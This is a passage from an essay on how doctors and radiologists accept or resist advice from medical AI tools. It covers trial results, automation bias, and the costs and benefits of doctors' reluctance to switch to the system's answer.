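If resistance fades as algorithms improve, we would expect doctors to make fuller use of more accurate ones. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between doctors alone and AI alone that doctors closed by using the AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes the trial in the first row, which was run in 2024 with 50 doctors. The figures for the oesophagus study come from the counts above.

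| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 2024 trial | 74% | 76% | about 90% | 13% |
| Barrett's oesophagus | 69% | 74% | 85% | 35% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

AI alone scored between 85% and 90% in every row, but doctors closed from 13% to 83% of the gap, so something other than the AI's accuracy must account for most of the difference. Everett's team used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, and GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both. But in Everett's study, the AI had instructions to work with the doctor. The doctors were also more used to AI, since 8% had never used a generative system, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The comparison is rough because the groups of doctors were different. The exact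 shares are also uncertain because the abstract of Everett's paper gives the score for AI alone as 90% instead of 87%, which would lower the last two shares to 47% and 67%.

Doctors in ordinary practice also came to accept an algorithm's findings more often, though the algorithm had not clearly improved. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists and about 117,000 scans at an American hospital system that introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots the tool flagged in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. The developers improved how the tool displayed its results, but its core function stayed the same.

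The researchers suggest three explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, they may have begun checking less carefully, or they may have worried about liability if they rejected a flag and the patient did have a clot. Most of the disagreements were not independently checked, so the data can't show which explanation is correct. Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert appeared, so starting their own reading did not stop them from accepting it, though they may not have reached a conclusion by then.

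Radiologists varied widely in how often they rejected the tool's flags. The typical radiologist rejected about 20% at first and almost none five years later. The most resistant 5% rejected about 65% at first, 30% by the second year, and 50% by the fifth. Years of experience made no clear difference. All of them used the same tool, so its accuracy can't explain this variation.

Radiologists rejected about 16% of the tool's answers when it found a clot and 3% when it found none, so they seemed much more sceptical of positive findings. But the tool flagged a clot in only about one scan in ten, and the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common as a share of all scans, at 1.7% and 1.6%.

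*Noise* proposes that people would be much more willing to accept an algorithm if it were almost perfect. These findings don't contradict that, because none of the algorithms was almost perfect. But many radiologists accepted nearly every flag from an imperfect tool, so an algorithm doesn't have to be almost perfect to be accepted. Many American doctors also didn't regularly use the ankle rule, even though it almost never misses a fracture, which suggests that near-perfection isn't enough either.

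### Accepting the machine's mistakes

A radiologist who accepts every flag a machine raises will also accept the wrong ones. Researchers call undue reliance on a machine's answers automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach et al., 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone accepts a wrong answer without examining it critically, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

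The errors can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
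|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the machine's suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably exaggerated the danger, because the researchers had built up trust and then made nearly a third of the suggestions wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions and incorrect advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice.

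A trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports that a statistical test could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments. But the result would look the same if they had paid little attention to the chatbot.

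Reluctance to accept advice lowers accuracy when a system is good and protects it when the system is bad. In 310 cases in the oesophagus study, either the unaided doctor or the system was right, but not both. The system was right in 240 of them and the doctor in 70. With the system's help, doctors switched to its answer in 36% of the cases where it was right and 29% of those where it was wrong. The first row of the table gives the resulting change in the number of correct answers. The second row gives the change if the system had been right in only 70 of the cases and the doctor in 240, with doctors switching at the same rates.

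| | Doctors never switch | Doctors switch as they did | Doctors always switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right in 240 of 310 | 0 | +66 | +170 |
| System right in 70 of 310 | 0 | −44 | −170 |

The doctors' reluctance led to 104 fewer correct answers with the good system, but would have led to 126 more with the bad one. A hospital that has checked its system and found it similar to the good one will get fewer correct answers if it encourages reluctance. A hospital that has bought a system trained on patients unlike its own may have one like the bad system without knowing it.

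Ideally, doctors would accept right answers much more often than wrong ones, but the gap between 36% and 29% is small. Doctors could see how confident the system was, because its highlighting of a suspicious area stayed steady when confidence was high and flickered on and off when it was low. Steady highlighting accompanied 82% of the changes from a wrong answer to a right one, but only 38% of the changes from right to wrong. Roser and his co-authors suggest that such systems display their confidence explicitly.

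Making people answer first is another way to limit the damage from a bad system. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who first decided how to handle a teaching situation were less often misled by bad AI advice. It also warns that a first answer can become a commitment that stops people from accepting good advice, which may have happened to the radiologists at Mars.

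Patients also seem to prefer that doctors decide first. In a vignette experiment in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), people disliked doctors using AI for diagnosis, but not if the doctor made an independent assessment before looking at its answer. They saw this as a safeguard against relying too much on the machine. To keep a patient's trust, a doctor might therefore decide before seeing the machine's answer, even when seeing it first would give a slightly better diagnosis.
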